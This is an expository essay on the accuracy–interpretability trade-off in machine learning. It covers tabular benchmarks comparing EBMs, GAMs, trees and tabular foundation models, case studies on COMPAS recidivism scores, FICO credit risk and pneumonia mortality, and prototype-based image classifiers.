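Rudin objected that Breiman judged all trees by CART. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, provide a test of how much that matters. On 79 tables with yes-or-no outcomes, they compared ordinary greedy trees, at most six levels deep, with trees from GOSDT, a global optimizer that Rudin helped develop. The optimized trees were considerably smaller but no more accurate, and the greedy trees had a slight advantage in accuracy. GOSDT also took about a hundred times as long.

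This result supports only part of Rudin's complaint. CART trees are larger than they need to be, so Breiman's examples understated how readable a tree can be, but a better search did not improve on the B he gave trees for prediction. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to GOSDT because it minimizes misclassification plus tree size, while Billa and colleagues scored the models by F1, which combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives found. They also found GOSDT sensitive to imbalance between the two classes. Even so, the stronger evidence against Breiman's grades comes from GAMs.

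### Comparisons that favour readable models

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tables and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. Billa and colleagues call this strong evidence against the presumed trade-off. For their own study, Billa and colleagues chose the EBM and IGANN, a GAM whose curves come from a neural network, because Kruschel's team had found that these two best combined accuracy and readability among modern GAMs. They were less convinced by that team's measure of interpretability, because its criteria gave decision trees a low rating.

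The word "strict" limits the conclusion, because a GAM may come close to the best opaque model on most tables and still perform slightly worse on nearly all of them. Results on twenty tables can refute the claim that readable models are always much worse, but a small average loss is harder to detect with so few tables.

The study by Billa and colleagues is much larger, with 216 tables, 137 of them with numerical outcomes. Its abstract gives the number of interpretable methods as sixteen, but only twelve are distinct, because four appear in both the regression and the classification experiments. The study includes no black boxes such as random forests, ordinary boosted ensembles or conventional neural networks. It therefore cannot measure how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model instead of a black box, though it does help in choosing among interpretable models.

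For numerical outcomes, the EBM ranked first. The next best were symbolic regression (which searches for a short mathematical formula), IGANN, and a polynomial model with a penalty on the number of terms. All the methods performed about equally well on tables where one variable was closely correlated with the outcome, but plain linear models did much worse on other tables.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the order of the models almost disappeared. The EBM had a slight advantage, naive Bayes did poorly, and the other models' results overlapped. Billa and colleagues also found no clear order under the Brier score, which evaluates the predicted probabilities and so could reveal differences that scoring each answer as right or wrong would hide. They had little success predicting the best classifier from properties of the table, such as its size, its class balance and how often neighbouring cases have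 different labels.

Their experiments with altered test data address part of Hand's objection. For numerical outcomes, they trained the models on three quarters of the range and tested them on the remaining quarter, so the models had to predict values unlike those they had seen. The EBM, symbolic regression and IGANN still ranked at the top, while trees and the polynomial model ranked lower than before. The study did not test a boosted ensemble or a neural network in the same way, so it does not show whether readable models lose less accuracy than opaque ones under these conditions.

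### How large the gap is

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared readable and opaque models under the same rules. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. The datasets they dropped included duplicates, tables derived from images, tables generated by formulas, and tables with fewer than 500 training rows. They then ran 16 kinds of model, trying a default setting and 200 random alternatives for most of them. The EBM's creators supplied its range of settings, so a careless choice by outsiders is unlikely to explain its results. Erickson and colleagues failed to enforce a one-hour training limit on the EBM, which helped it slightly.

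The strongest results come from "tuned and ensembled" versions, which combine the predictions of several settings of the same kind of model. In this form, RealMLP, a neural network, led the full table with an Elo rating of 1569. The EBM had 1292 and linear models 919. The ratings are scaled so that a random forest with default settings has 1000.

Elo ratings come from chess. Each comparison of two models counts as a match, and the model with the better score wins. If one model's rating is D points higher, its expected share of wins is

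1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

The EBM is 277 points behind RealMLP, so RealMLP should win about 83% of their matches. A win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.1. A model slightly worse than its rivals on every table would therefore have a very low rating, although a user might never notice the difference.

The second measure, improvability, does take the size of the loss into account. For each table it gives the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than the error of the model in question:

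(error − best error) / error × 100%.

Erickson and colleagues average this over all the tables and report 14.4% for the EBM and 6.4% for RealMLP. Even the best model overall has a positive figure because no model is best on every table.

When the score is AUC, the error in this formula is 1 − AUC, so improvability depends heavily on how close the best model is to perfect. On a dataset of airline passengers' satisfaction, the EBM's AUC is 0.986 and the best model's is 0.995, so the error could fall from 0.014 to 0.005, an improvability of about 64%. On a dataset about whether drivers would accept a coupon, the EBM's AUC is 0.807 and the best model's is 0.852. That gap is five times as large, but the improvability is only 23%.

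The AUC values are easier to interpret than the Elo ratings. On the first 25 of the 30 tables with yes-or-no outcomes listed in the paper, RealMLP beat the EBM 20 times, which is close to what the Elo ratings predict. The mean difference in AUC was 0.005 and the median was 0.002. The median difference means that among 1,000 random pairs of a positive and a negative case, RealMLP puts two more pairs in the right order than the EBM does.

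The results on six of these tables show how much the gap varies. The last column gives the best score from any single type of model in any setting, and the other columns give scores for the tuned and ensembled versions.

| Table | Rows | Logistic regression | Random forest | EBM | RealMLP | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers in financial distress | 150,000 | 0.841 | 0.863 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.867 |
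| Home-equity loans (FICO) | 10,459 | 0.786 | 0.793 | 0.799 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| Credit-card default | 30,000 | 0.745 | 0.780 | 0.784 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.831 | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.836 | 0.844 |
| Airline satisfaction | 129,880 | 0.965 | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Coupons for drivers | 12,684 | 0.735 | 0.822 | 0.807 | 0.849 | 0.852 |

The "best" column slightly overstates how well the opaque models do, because the top model is chosen after the test and some of its lead is luck. Even so, the EBM was within 0.01 of the best score on 17 of the 25 tables.

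On a table of bank customers, the EBM's AUC is 0.763 and the highest is 0.766. Seven other models fall within that 0.003 gap. If this happens on many tables, the EBM ends up well down the ranking even though its scores are almost as good as the leader's.

On the same 25 tables, logistic regression's AUC was on average about 0.029 below RealMLP's, compared with 0.005 for the EBM. Most of the linear model's loss therefore comes from fitting only straight lines. The EBM's curves and few pair terms recover about four fifths of that loss and can still be plotted.

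The EBM beat the random forest on 19 of these 25 tables. Over the whole benchmark, the EBM's rating was 1292 and the forest's 1201. Breiman gave random forests an A+ for prediction and based his dilemma on them. A readable model has now outperformed that opaque one, although newer opaque models have outperformed both.

### Where the gap is wider

The coupon table fits poorly with the view that noisy outcomes make simple models sufficient. The best AUC is 0.852, so the outcome is far from certain given the inputs, yet the EBM still trails by 0.045. A random forest also beats the EBM. This is probably because acceptance depends on combinations of three or more facts, such as the type of coupon, the time of day and who else is in the car, which pair terms cannot represent. The table comes from a paper by Wang, Rudin and colleagues on interpretable rule sets. Rules can express such combinations,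 so a readable model made of rules might do better here, but Erickson and colleagues did not include one.

The gap is also wider for numerical outcomes. On the first ten of the benchmark's 13 such tables, the EBM's typical error was larger than RealMLP's on eight, and the median excess was about 9%. For diamond prices, the EBM's error was $612 and RealMLP's was $514. For medical insurance costs, the EBM did slightly better, with $4,499 against $4,535. The largest gap was on wind-tunnel measurements of noise from an aircraft wing section, where the EBM's error was 1.9 decibels and RealMLP's was 1.1.

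An average over both kinds of table cannot show whether noise makes the gap smaller. Insurance costs vary a great deal between people whose records are identical, while a wind tunnel gives nearly the same reading whenever the settings are the same. Erickson and colleagues do not estimate the error floor for any table, so a reader cannot tell directly how close the best model comes to it.

Rudin and colleagues found that different kinds of models performed similarly on the FICO loans. In TabArena, forests, boosted trees, neural networks and the EBM all have an AUC between 0.793 and 0.801 on those loans, so the columns probably contain little information about who will repay beyond what these models already use.

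Large samples favour complex models, but on noisy tables the advantage can be small. With 150,000 borrowers, the best opaque model led the EBM by only 0.002. The additive form seems to lose little on this table, and more rows would not change that.

### What the rules leave out

Two of the benchmark's rules matter for Hand's and Rudin's arguments. The first is that Erickson and colleagues kept only tables that can sensibly be split at random into training and test cases. They excluded tables that call for training on earlier cases and testing on later ones, or for keeping all of one person's records together. Of the tables that met their other criteria, this rule excluded 68 and kept 51. A lender predicts next year's defaults from past years' loans, so random splits remove the changes in the population that Hand thought would outweigh small differences in accuracy. Those changes might harm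 the opaque models more or the readable ones more, and the ranking does not show which.

The second rule is that every model receives the columns as they are. Erickson and colleagues note that further work on the columns could improve the scores and change the order of the models. Such work helped Rudin's team on the New York power grid. Readable models make it easier, but the benchmark's scores don't reflect this.

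Ensembling may make the EBM in the ranking harder to read. When several additive models predict a price, averaging their predictions is the same as averaging their curves, so the result is still a GAM. But it may have many more pair terms, because each model can choose different ones. For yes-or-no outcomes, the result is a GAM only if the software averages log-odds, because an average of probabilities is not exactly a sum of curves.

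An EBM tuned without this extra ensembling is simpler and performs almost as well, with a rating of 1236 and an improvability of 15.0%. RealMLP gains far more from ensembling. Without it, RealMLP's rating falls to 1349, only 113 points above the EBM's, and CatBoost, a boosted ensemble of trees, leads at 1475. CatBoost would be expected to beat the EBM about 80% of the time, so the opaque models lead with or without the extra ensembling.

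In the ranking, an EBM also counts as equally readable on every table, even though one table, on the biological effects of molecules, has almost 1,800 columns and would produce more curves than anyone could take in. Billa and colleagues count the nodes in each tree and the non-zero weights in each linear model, but only to compare models of the same type. They consider interpretability too subjective to score across types. Neither team asked people to use the models, so the benchmarks measure how well models with a readable form predict, not whether anyone understands them.

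### Tabular foundation models

The newest competing models are tabular foundation models, which have already learned their parameters from many other tables, whereas an ordinary model learns them from the table at hand. A foundation model takes the whole training table and the new cases as input and predicts in one pass through the network, without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

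The first TabArena paper included TabPFNv2, which was then limited to tables with at most 10,000 training rows and 500 columns. Fifteen of the 25 tables discussed above were small enough. Tuned and ensembled TabPFNv2 led the EBM on these 15 tables by a median of 0.005 in AUC and a mean of 0.008, while RealMLP's median lead was 0.003. Pretraining therefore widened the gap, but the mean lead was still below one percentage point.

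Later versions can handle much larger tables. Prior Labs, the company behind the series, describes the newest in *TabPFN-3* (May 2026). It trained the network only on synthetic tables and gives a limit of one million rows for tables with up to 200 columns. According to Prior Labs, a single pass of TabPFN-3 beats every other model on TabArena, including tuned and ensembled ones. A version called Thinking, which spends more computation on each table, leads every model outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 Elo points, and by 420 points on the benchmark's tables with 10,000 to 100,000 rows.

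Under the Elo formula, a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of matches, and a 420-point lead about 92%. Like the earlier ratings, these figures do not measure how much more accurate the predictions are. They also come from the company that sells the model. Two of TabArena's creators helped create TabPFNv2, and one of them, Frank Hutter, is affiliated with Prior Labs. Erickson and colleagues disclose these ties and publish their code so that others can check the results.

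The new models weaken one of Rudin's claims, that neural networks have made little difference on noisy problems. Neural networks now lead the ranking for ordinary tables, and many of those tables have noisy outcomes. Her claim holds up better when models are compared by AUC, at least for the models in the 2025 paper. On the noisy credit tables, the networks beat the EBM by 0.001 to 0.004 in AUC.

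TabPFN-3 is a black box in Rudin's sense. Its classifier has 53 million parameters, and the Thinking version is available only through Prior Labs' interface or under a commercial licence. The company advertises faster calculation of SHAP values, which divide a prediction into contributions from individual columns, but these are post hoc explanations.

### Visible weights and hidden similarity

One part of TabPFN-3 is easier to follow. For yes-or-no outcomes and other classifications, its last step is a weighted average of the labels in the training table:

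probability of default = Σ wₙ × yₙ.

Here yₙ is 1 if past borrower n defaulted and 0 if not, and the weights wₙ add up to 1. Suppose the network bases its prediction for a new applicant on three past borrowers. Borrowers A and B defaulted and have weights of 0.5 and 0.2, while borrower C repaid and has a weight of 0.3. The predicted risk of default is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, or 70%. Anyone can check the sum and look up the three borrowers.

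Prior Labs describes this step as a soft form of nearest-neighbour prediction. Ordinary k-nearest neighbours finds the k most similar past cases and predicts from their outcomes. Billa and colleagues class it as interpretable because each prediction depends only on stored cases and the similarity measure shows the influence of each variable. With a simple measure, such as the difference in income plus the difference in age, a person can work out why A is closer to the applicant than C.

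KernelICL, a method from 2026, makes a foundation model easier to interpret by basing its predictions on visible weights over the training cases. Its reported accuracy is 82.88% on 55 datasets, within 0.2% of TabICL, an opaque foundation model. If that result holds up, showing the weights barely reduces accuracy. The weights also have an advantage over a post hoc explanation because the model calculates its answer from them.

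The measure of similarity remains opaque. TabPFN-3 first turns each row into an embedding, a long list of numbers that the network has learned to compute, and the weights depend on how well two embeddings match. The applicant can see that borrower A counted for half of the prediction, but not whether this was because of A's income, A's late payments or some combination of the two. The applicant also cannot tell from the weights how paying off a credit card would change the prediction, because the whole network has to run again and may draw on different earlier borrowers.

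The embedding may even contain the prediction already. In TabPFN-3, the network receives the labels of the training rows from the start, and the rows exchange information through many layers before the final average. In an extreme case, the network could estimate the applicant's risk in those layers and then place the applicant beside past borrowers with a similar estimated risk. The weighted average would be correct and the borrowers would be real, but they would not explain how the network made its estimate.

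A reader can partly check for this by comparing the applicant, column by column, with the borrowers who have the largest weights. If they are alike in ways that matter for credit, the prediction gains some support. If they are not, the network relies on some other pattern, but the reader can't tell which. The check becomes impractical if the weight is spread over thousands of rows.

In-context local linear models, proposed in October 2026, give each new case its own linear formula. An applicant might see that one more late payment would add three percentage points to the predicted risk, which is more useful than a list of past borrowers. But the formula holds only near that applicant, and the next person may get a different one. In an EBM, everyone with two late payments gets the same contribution from the late-payment curve, and any pair term that modifies it can be plotted. With local formulas,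 a reader who wants to know why one late payment adds three points for one applicant and one point for another has to examine how the network chose the formulas, and that choice still depends on an embedding.

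## Case studies in justice, credit and medicine

Benchmarks average results across many tables. Studies of a single problem are much narrower, but they describe what the columns contain, what the predictions are for, and what people notice when they read the model. The best-known ones concern defendants, borrowers and hospital patients.

### Three rules against COMPAS

COMPAS is commercial software that courts in the United States use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It gives each person a score from 1 to 10, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin sets a model against it that anyone can apply by hand:

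- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules predict no arrest for a 22-year-old with one prior offence and an arrest for a 50-year-old with four. An algorithm called CORELS produced the list from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, by minimizing the error rate plus a penalty for each rule. Rudin describes the model as using only age and past crimes, although its first rule also uses sex.

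Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, compared readable rule lists with COMPAS on ten test portions of the Florida data. On average, the lists were correct for 66.5% of defendants and COMPAS for 66.0%, counting a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of arrest. Both figures varied by almost two points between portions, so the half-point lead means little. Both methods also had much higher rates of true and false positives for black defendants than for white ones.

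The tie in accuracy is weaker evidence against the trade-off than it first appears, because COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret. Rudin points out that experts designed it from surveys without machine learning, and that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if the company published it. The tie gives courts a reason not to pay for a secret formula, but testing the trade-off requires comparing an interpretable model with a complicated one.

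Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, fitted logistic regression and boosted trees to seven variables from the same Florida records, including age, sex, prior crimes and the current charge. Over 1,000 random test sets, 95% of the accuracies fell between 65.0% and 70.3% for logistic regression and between 65.7% and 71.0% for the boosted trees. The corresponding AUC ranges were 0.694 to 0.751 and 0.705 to 0.764. At the midpoints of these ranges, the opaque boosted trees led by about one point on either measure.

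Rudin also contrasts the two or three facts in the rule list with the 130 or more that COMPAS requires. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, she argues, more than half of all surveys will contain an error (about 73% for 130 independent entries). Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues dispute part of this in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*. They say that COMPAS collects many facts about circumstances that can change, but that relatively few of these affect the overall risk score. If they are right, many typing errors would not change the score, and COMPAS is closer in size to the simple models than the count of 130 implies.

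### Two variables and twenty strangers

The rejoinder was to Dressel and Farid (2018), who concluded in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* that COMPAS is no more accurate than untrained people. They also fitted a logistic regression to two variables, age and total number of previous convictions. It performed almost identically to COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*

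People paid through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read short descriptions of real defendants. Each person judged 50 defendants and learned after every answer whether it was correct. The average participant was right 62% of the time, with individuals ranging from 38% to 80%. The majority vote of the twenty people who judged each defendant was right 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS.

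Holsinger and colleagues object that this arrangement helped the participants. The descriptions left out the many irrelevant details in a real case file, and the feedback gave participants training that judges rarely get. Participants could also earn a $5 bonus for exceeding 65% accuracy. Even with this help, individual participants did slightly worse than COMPAS, a statistically significant difference.

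Bansak objects to the score because courts may need a probability. The level of risk that justifies detention can differ from the level that justifies supervision. He treated the share of the twenty votes for "will reoffend" as a probability and found it overconfident. For example, if 18 of 20 people predict an arrest for each defendant in a group and 70% of the group are arrested, the votes give a forecast of 90% when the accurate forecast is 70%. Both forecasts give the same yes-or-no prediction, but the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, is 0.25 for the 90% forecast and 0.21 for the 70% forecast, where lower is better.

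On the real data, the pooled votes scored 0.240, barely better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for everybody. Logistic regression scored between 0.203 and 0.222, and boosted trees between 0.196 and 0.217. Both models did clearly better than the pooled votes on this measure, and the difference between the readable model (logistic regression) and the opaque one (boosted trees) was small.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, reran the experiment with 645 participants and four datasets. Under the original conditions, accuracy was 64% for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for their own logistic regression, nearly the same as in the original study. About 48% of those defendants were arrested again, so predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right 52% of the time.

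In the other three datasets, reoffending was less common and people did worse than the algorithms. When predicting which defendants would be arrested for a violent crime (11% were), COMPAS and logistic regression were both right 89% of the time. Participants who received no feedback were right 60% of the time because they greatly overestimated the risk. But always predicting "no arrest" would also be right 89% of the time, so this accuracy doesn't show that either model is useful.

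Lin and colleagues therefore also tested how well the participants and logistic regression ranked people by risk. Two of the datasets had ten more facts about each person, including work, education and drug use. These facts hardly changed the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, because few people had an estimated risk above 50% with or without them, but they improved logistic regression's ranking. In the dataset with the lowest rate of reoffending, the half of the group that logistic regression ranked as riskiest contained 80% of those who later returned to prison, compared with 58% for the half that the participants ranked as riskiest and an expected 50% for a random half.

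The apparent limit on predicting reoffending therefore came partly from the choice of score and the small number of recorded facts. But the model that used the extra facts was readable, so the richer data did not by themselves require a black box.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO, the credit-scoring company where Hoadley had worked, invited researchers to build an explainable model of credit risk. It supplied data on about 10,000 applications for credit lines secured on a home, with 23 variables for each. The model had to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments during the first two years.

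Rudin later wrote that FICO told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, which she takes as evidence of blind belief in the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Her team's 2018 paper describes the rules more mildly, as requiring explanations but not necessarily a readable model. FICO referred to models with both high accuracy and explainability when it announced the winners. Entrants could at least submit a readable model, as her team did.

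That paper, by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, describes an additive model in two layers. The team sorted the 23 columns into ten subscales, such as one for delinquency, with one to four columns in each. Within a subscale, each column contributes points through a step function. One column is an external estimate of the applicant's risk, on which higher values are better. The points for it are as follows:

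| External estimate | Points towards default |
|---|---|
| Below 64 | +1.799 |
| 64 to 70 | +1.017 |
| 71 to 75 | +0.269 |
| 76 to 80 | −0.326 |
| 81 or more | −1.094 |

The software builds this table from the bottom row up. Everyone with a recorded estimate starts at −1.094. An estimate below 81 adds 0.768, one below 76 adds a further 0.595, and so on. The team required every addition to be zero or more, so a higher estimate can never raise the predicted risk. FICO had asked for this property, and an applicant could reasonably expect it.

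An S-shaped function then converts the points in each subscale into a probability of default based on that subscale alone. The model takes a weighted sum of the ten probabilities and applies the same kind of function to get its final prediction. For one applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, delinquency contributed 1.973 points to the sum and the length of time accounts had been open contributed 1.947. These contributions are steps in the calculation of the 95.2%, unlike a post hoc explanation.

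The model's accuracy, averaged over five random splits of the data, was about the same as that of the standard machine-learning methods Chen and colleagues tried. They had expected this because each of the 23 columns is already meaningful, so the algorithm does not have to construct its own representation. Like Rudin's argument in 2019, theirs is based on meaningful inputs rather than noise.

The model earned FICO's Recognition Award, but the award is weak evidence of accuracy because FICO judged entries largely on their explanations. The team that scored highest in the main evaluation had given explanations that a data scientist could use quickly and well without seeing the model's prediction. TabArena provides better evidence of accuracy, because outsiders ran many methods on the same loans and found that the EBM's AUC was within 0.002 of the best.

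Two properties of the data limit what the tie can prove. First, a longer account, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), treats the applicants as a group that someone had already screened as at risk of default, using a rule that FICO did not disclose. If the screening removed people who were obviously likely to repay, it also removed the easiest cases to predict, and perhaps some differences between models. Second, the external risk estimate is calculated elsewhere, so a reader can see exactly how many points it adds, but not why one applicant's estimate is 62 and another's is 75.

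### Pneumonia and the asthma rule

In the mid-1990s a research project in the United States tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted deaths best, but the researchers judged them too dangerous to try on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

Their reason came from a less accurate method that learned explicit rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A system that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

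The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it for asthma, for example by removing that column and retraining it. They decided against using the network because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed, perhaps one involving pregnant women. In logistic regression, they could find the weight on asthma and change it.

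Two decades later Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 columns. They fitted a GAM with ten pair terms, the same form as an EBM, and tested it on 4,352 of the patients. They also applied it to a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. That dataset had 3,956 columns, with 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing. The AUCs were:

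| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pair terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (a boosted ensemble) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

On the pneumonia data, the readable model had the highest AUC, but all five models were within 0.015 of each other. About 11% of the patients died, which suggests roughly 470 deaths in the test set and a standard error of about 0.01 for each AUC. The comparison also didn't include a neural network. Caruana and colleagues recall that the neural networks of the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, which would put them about level with the GAM.

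The readmission scores are more precise because the test set is large. On that set, the GAM with pair terms tied with boosting, while logistic regression scored 0.03 lower. The GAM had 4,456 terms, and no doctor will inspect that many graphs, so Caruana and colleagues read it one patient at a time, sorting the terms by how much each adds to that patient's risk. For a patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the leading terms were counts of recent hospital stays, including 19 in the past year. This makes individual predictions easy to follow, but an error that affects only a few patients could go unnoticed among the thousands of terms.

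The pneumonia model was small enough to inspect as a whole, and it showed the asthma pattern again, along with others that the earlier project had not recognized. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, possibly because such patients also receive earlier or more aggressive care. A doctor can delete a suspicious term or redraw its curve, but the repair may be incomplete because boosting spreads a shared pattern over related variables. For example, part of the effect of asthma could remain in the curves for wheezing or lung disease.

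Measuring accuracy on held-out patients would not have exposed the problem, because the patients in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set. The asthma term therefore helped to predict their outcomes, and deleting it would probably lower the AUC. In slides for a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the original model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. Insurers need to predict outcomes under the usual care, whereas a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care.

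### Reviews of clinical prediction

Both of Caruana's datasets come from one group of researchers, who were promoting the model that did well on them. In 2019, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues published a wider check, *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models*. They collected 282 comparisons of the two methods from 71 studies and sorted them by how well the researchers in each study had guarded against bias, for example by testing both models properly on new patients.

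In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in the logit of the AUC was zero, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.18. For a model with an AUC of 0.75, that interval is about 0.03 in either direction. In the 137 comparisons with a high risk of bias, machine learning had the higher AUC, by an average of 0.34 on the logit scale, which would raise an AUC of 0.75 by about 0.06. This pattern fits Rudin's complaint that journals prefer papers with large gains and so encourage researchers to neglect the simpler method they are trying to beat.

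The review's finding may not hold for every kind of clinical data. The median study had 1,250 patients and 19 candidate predictors, a setting where simple models already have a theoretical advantage. The review also counted single classification trees as machine learning, so its average does not measure the performance of the best opaque models. In the readmission study, which had more than a hundred times as many patients as the median study, logistic regression clearly reduced accuracy, although a GAM recovered the loss.

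### When equal scores reflect missing signal

When a readable model and an opaque one are equally accurate, the readable model may capture everything that matters, or the recorded variables may contain too little information for any model to predict well. Bansak raises this question about reoffending, where it is unclear whether the outcome is inherently hard to predict or nobody has collected the right variables.

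Suppose 60% of a group of patients with identical records recover. No model using only those records can be right about more than 60% of them, so a GAM and a neural network might tie at 60%. That tie doesn't show whether the network would do better if the hospital added a scan of each patient. If the useful information in the scan is the width of a tumour, a radiologist can record it in one column, and both models might reach 90%. If it is a texture that nobody can describe, the network might reach 90% while the GAM stays at 60%.

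The pneumonia table shows how this could happen. Seven of its columns come from chest X-rays, but each records only a yes-or-no finding, such as whether a lung had collapsed, so any other information in the X-rays was lost before anyone fitted a model. On another pneumonia dataset from the same project, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77, a gap large enough to matter to patients. Caruana and colleagues did not report a GAM for that dataset, so we don't know how much of the gap a more accurate readable model would have closed.

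Adding columns does not always improve predictions. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams received almost 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, covering a child's birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship.

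The organizers scored the predictions by R², which is 0 for a model that predicts the average for everyone and 1 for a perfect one. The best entries reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a regression on four variables: the mother's education, her marital status, her race or ethnicity, and an earlier measurement related to the outcome. The teams also tended to make their largest errors on the same families, which suggests that the data lacked information that any method would need to predict those families' outcomes.

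The challenge is strong evidence that complex models can do little better than a simple one, even with data from a rich survey. It is weaker evidence that the survey contained no complicated patterns, because there were three times as many variables as families, and a flexible model needs many cases to distinguish such patterns from chance. The variables also already suited a readable model, since people had written each survey question to have a meaning. A scan, by contrast, provides raw signals.

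The missing-signal argument therefore limits what one can conclude from a tie. One can fairly say that a black box gains little on these columns, and a court or lender that has only these columns can act on that. Rudin proposes a rule along these lines that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. But a vendor could answer that its black box uses scans or doctors' notes that the readable model cannot take in. A fair test would then compare the black box on its raw inputs with the best readable model that people could build after turning those inputs into meaningful columns.

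### Repairing the data

Rudin's project on the New York electrical grid is an example of that kind of work. The team wanted to predict which manholes would have fires, explosions or similar events. Its sources included free-text trouble tickets, accounting records of cables and the results of a new inspection programme, which were hard to combine in one database. Much of the information was therefore missing from the table until people found a way to extract it. While interpreting its models, the team corrected problems in the dataset and discovered that some of its assumptions about how the data arose were false. Rudin credits the project's gains in accuracy to this work.

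The pneumonia model led to a similar discovery. Its curve for heart rate had an odd shape, with high risk at both ends and almost no change between 40 and 120 beats a minute. Caruana and colleagues checked the data and found no recorded values in that range. A heart rate that was normal or unmeasured had been coded as 0, and 91% of patients had a 0. An analyst who knows this can ask for the original measurements, which might contain information that the coding removed. A boosted ensemble trained on the same zeros could have scored just as well without anyone noticing them.

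Someone reading a model can thus learn that a signal is missing, and sometimes where to look for it, if they know the subject well enough to notice that a curve is strange. This does not guarantee a higher score, as the asthma term shows.

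## Image classifiers built to be interpretable

The readable models that work well on tables stop being readable when the inputs are pixels. The same pixel may show part of a bird's wing in one photograph and sky in the next, so a curve for its brightness would average over unrelated things, and a reader would learn nothing about birds from a split on it.

Models of this kind also predict poorly. On handwritten ZIP-code digits, Breiman's CART tree made almost three times as many errors as the random forest. Digits are easier to classify than photographs because each image shows one digit on a plain background, and a given pixel usually covers about the same part of the digit.

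In their survey *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out that using fewer variables makes a model of tabular data easier to read, but a photograph classifier that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. They recommend neural networks that make some of their intermediate steps visible.

Most of these networks start with a backbone, a large network that turns a picture into features, the lists of numbers it has learned to compute. The interpretable part, the head, turns the features into a prediction. A better backbone tends to improve any head, so a fair test compares the interpretable head with an ordinary one on the same backbone. Researchers often test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs covering 1,000 kinds of object, and CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.

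### Prototype networks

ProtoPNet, a design from 2019 that Rudin helped create, classifies a photograph by comparing its parts with parts of other photographs. The backbone divides the picture into a coarse grid, for example seven cells by seven, and produces a list of numbers for each cell. The network compares every cell with every prototype, a learned list of the same length that stands for some part, such as a red crest. For each prototype it keeps only the highest similarity anywhere in the grid. It then adds up these similarities with a weight for each species:

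score for a species = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Here s₁ measures the best match to prototype 1, and w₁ is that prototype's weight in the species' score. Suppose a photograph matches a red-crest prototype at 0.9 and a black-mask prototype at 0.8, and the cardinal's weights for them are 5 and 3. These matches add 4.5 and 2.4 to the cardinal's score.

During training, the software moves each prototype onto the nearest patch from a training photograph. For each comparison, a reader can therefore see both the patch in the new picture and the training patch it resembles.

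The original design, ProtoPNet, seems to have been somewhat less accurate than an ordinary classifier. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lists it at 79.2% on CUB with a ResNet-50 backbone, a standard 50-layer CNN. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) lists an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier at 84.5%. The two figures may come from different training conditions, which greatly affect prototype networks. When *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) reran several of these networks under what it calls suboptimal conditions, ProtoPNet scored 70.2%. ProtoPool, a successor that shares prototypes between species, scored 67.3%, although other comparisons list it at 85.5%.

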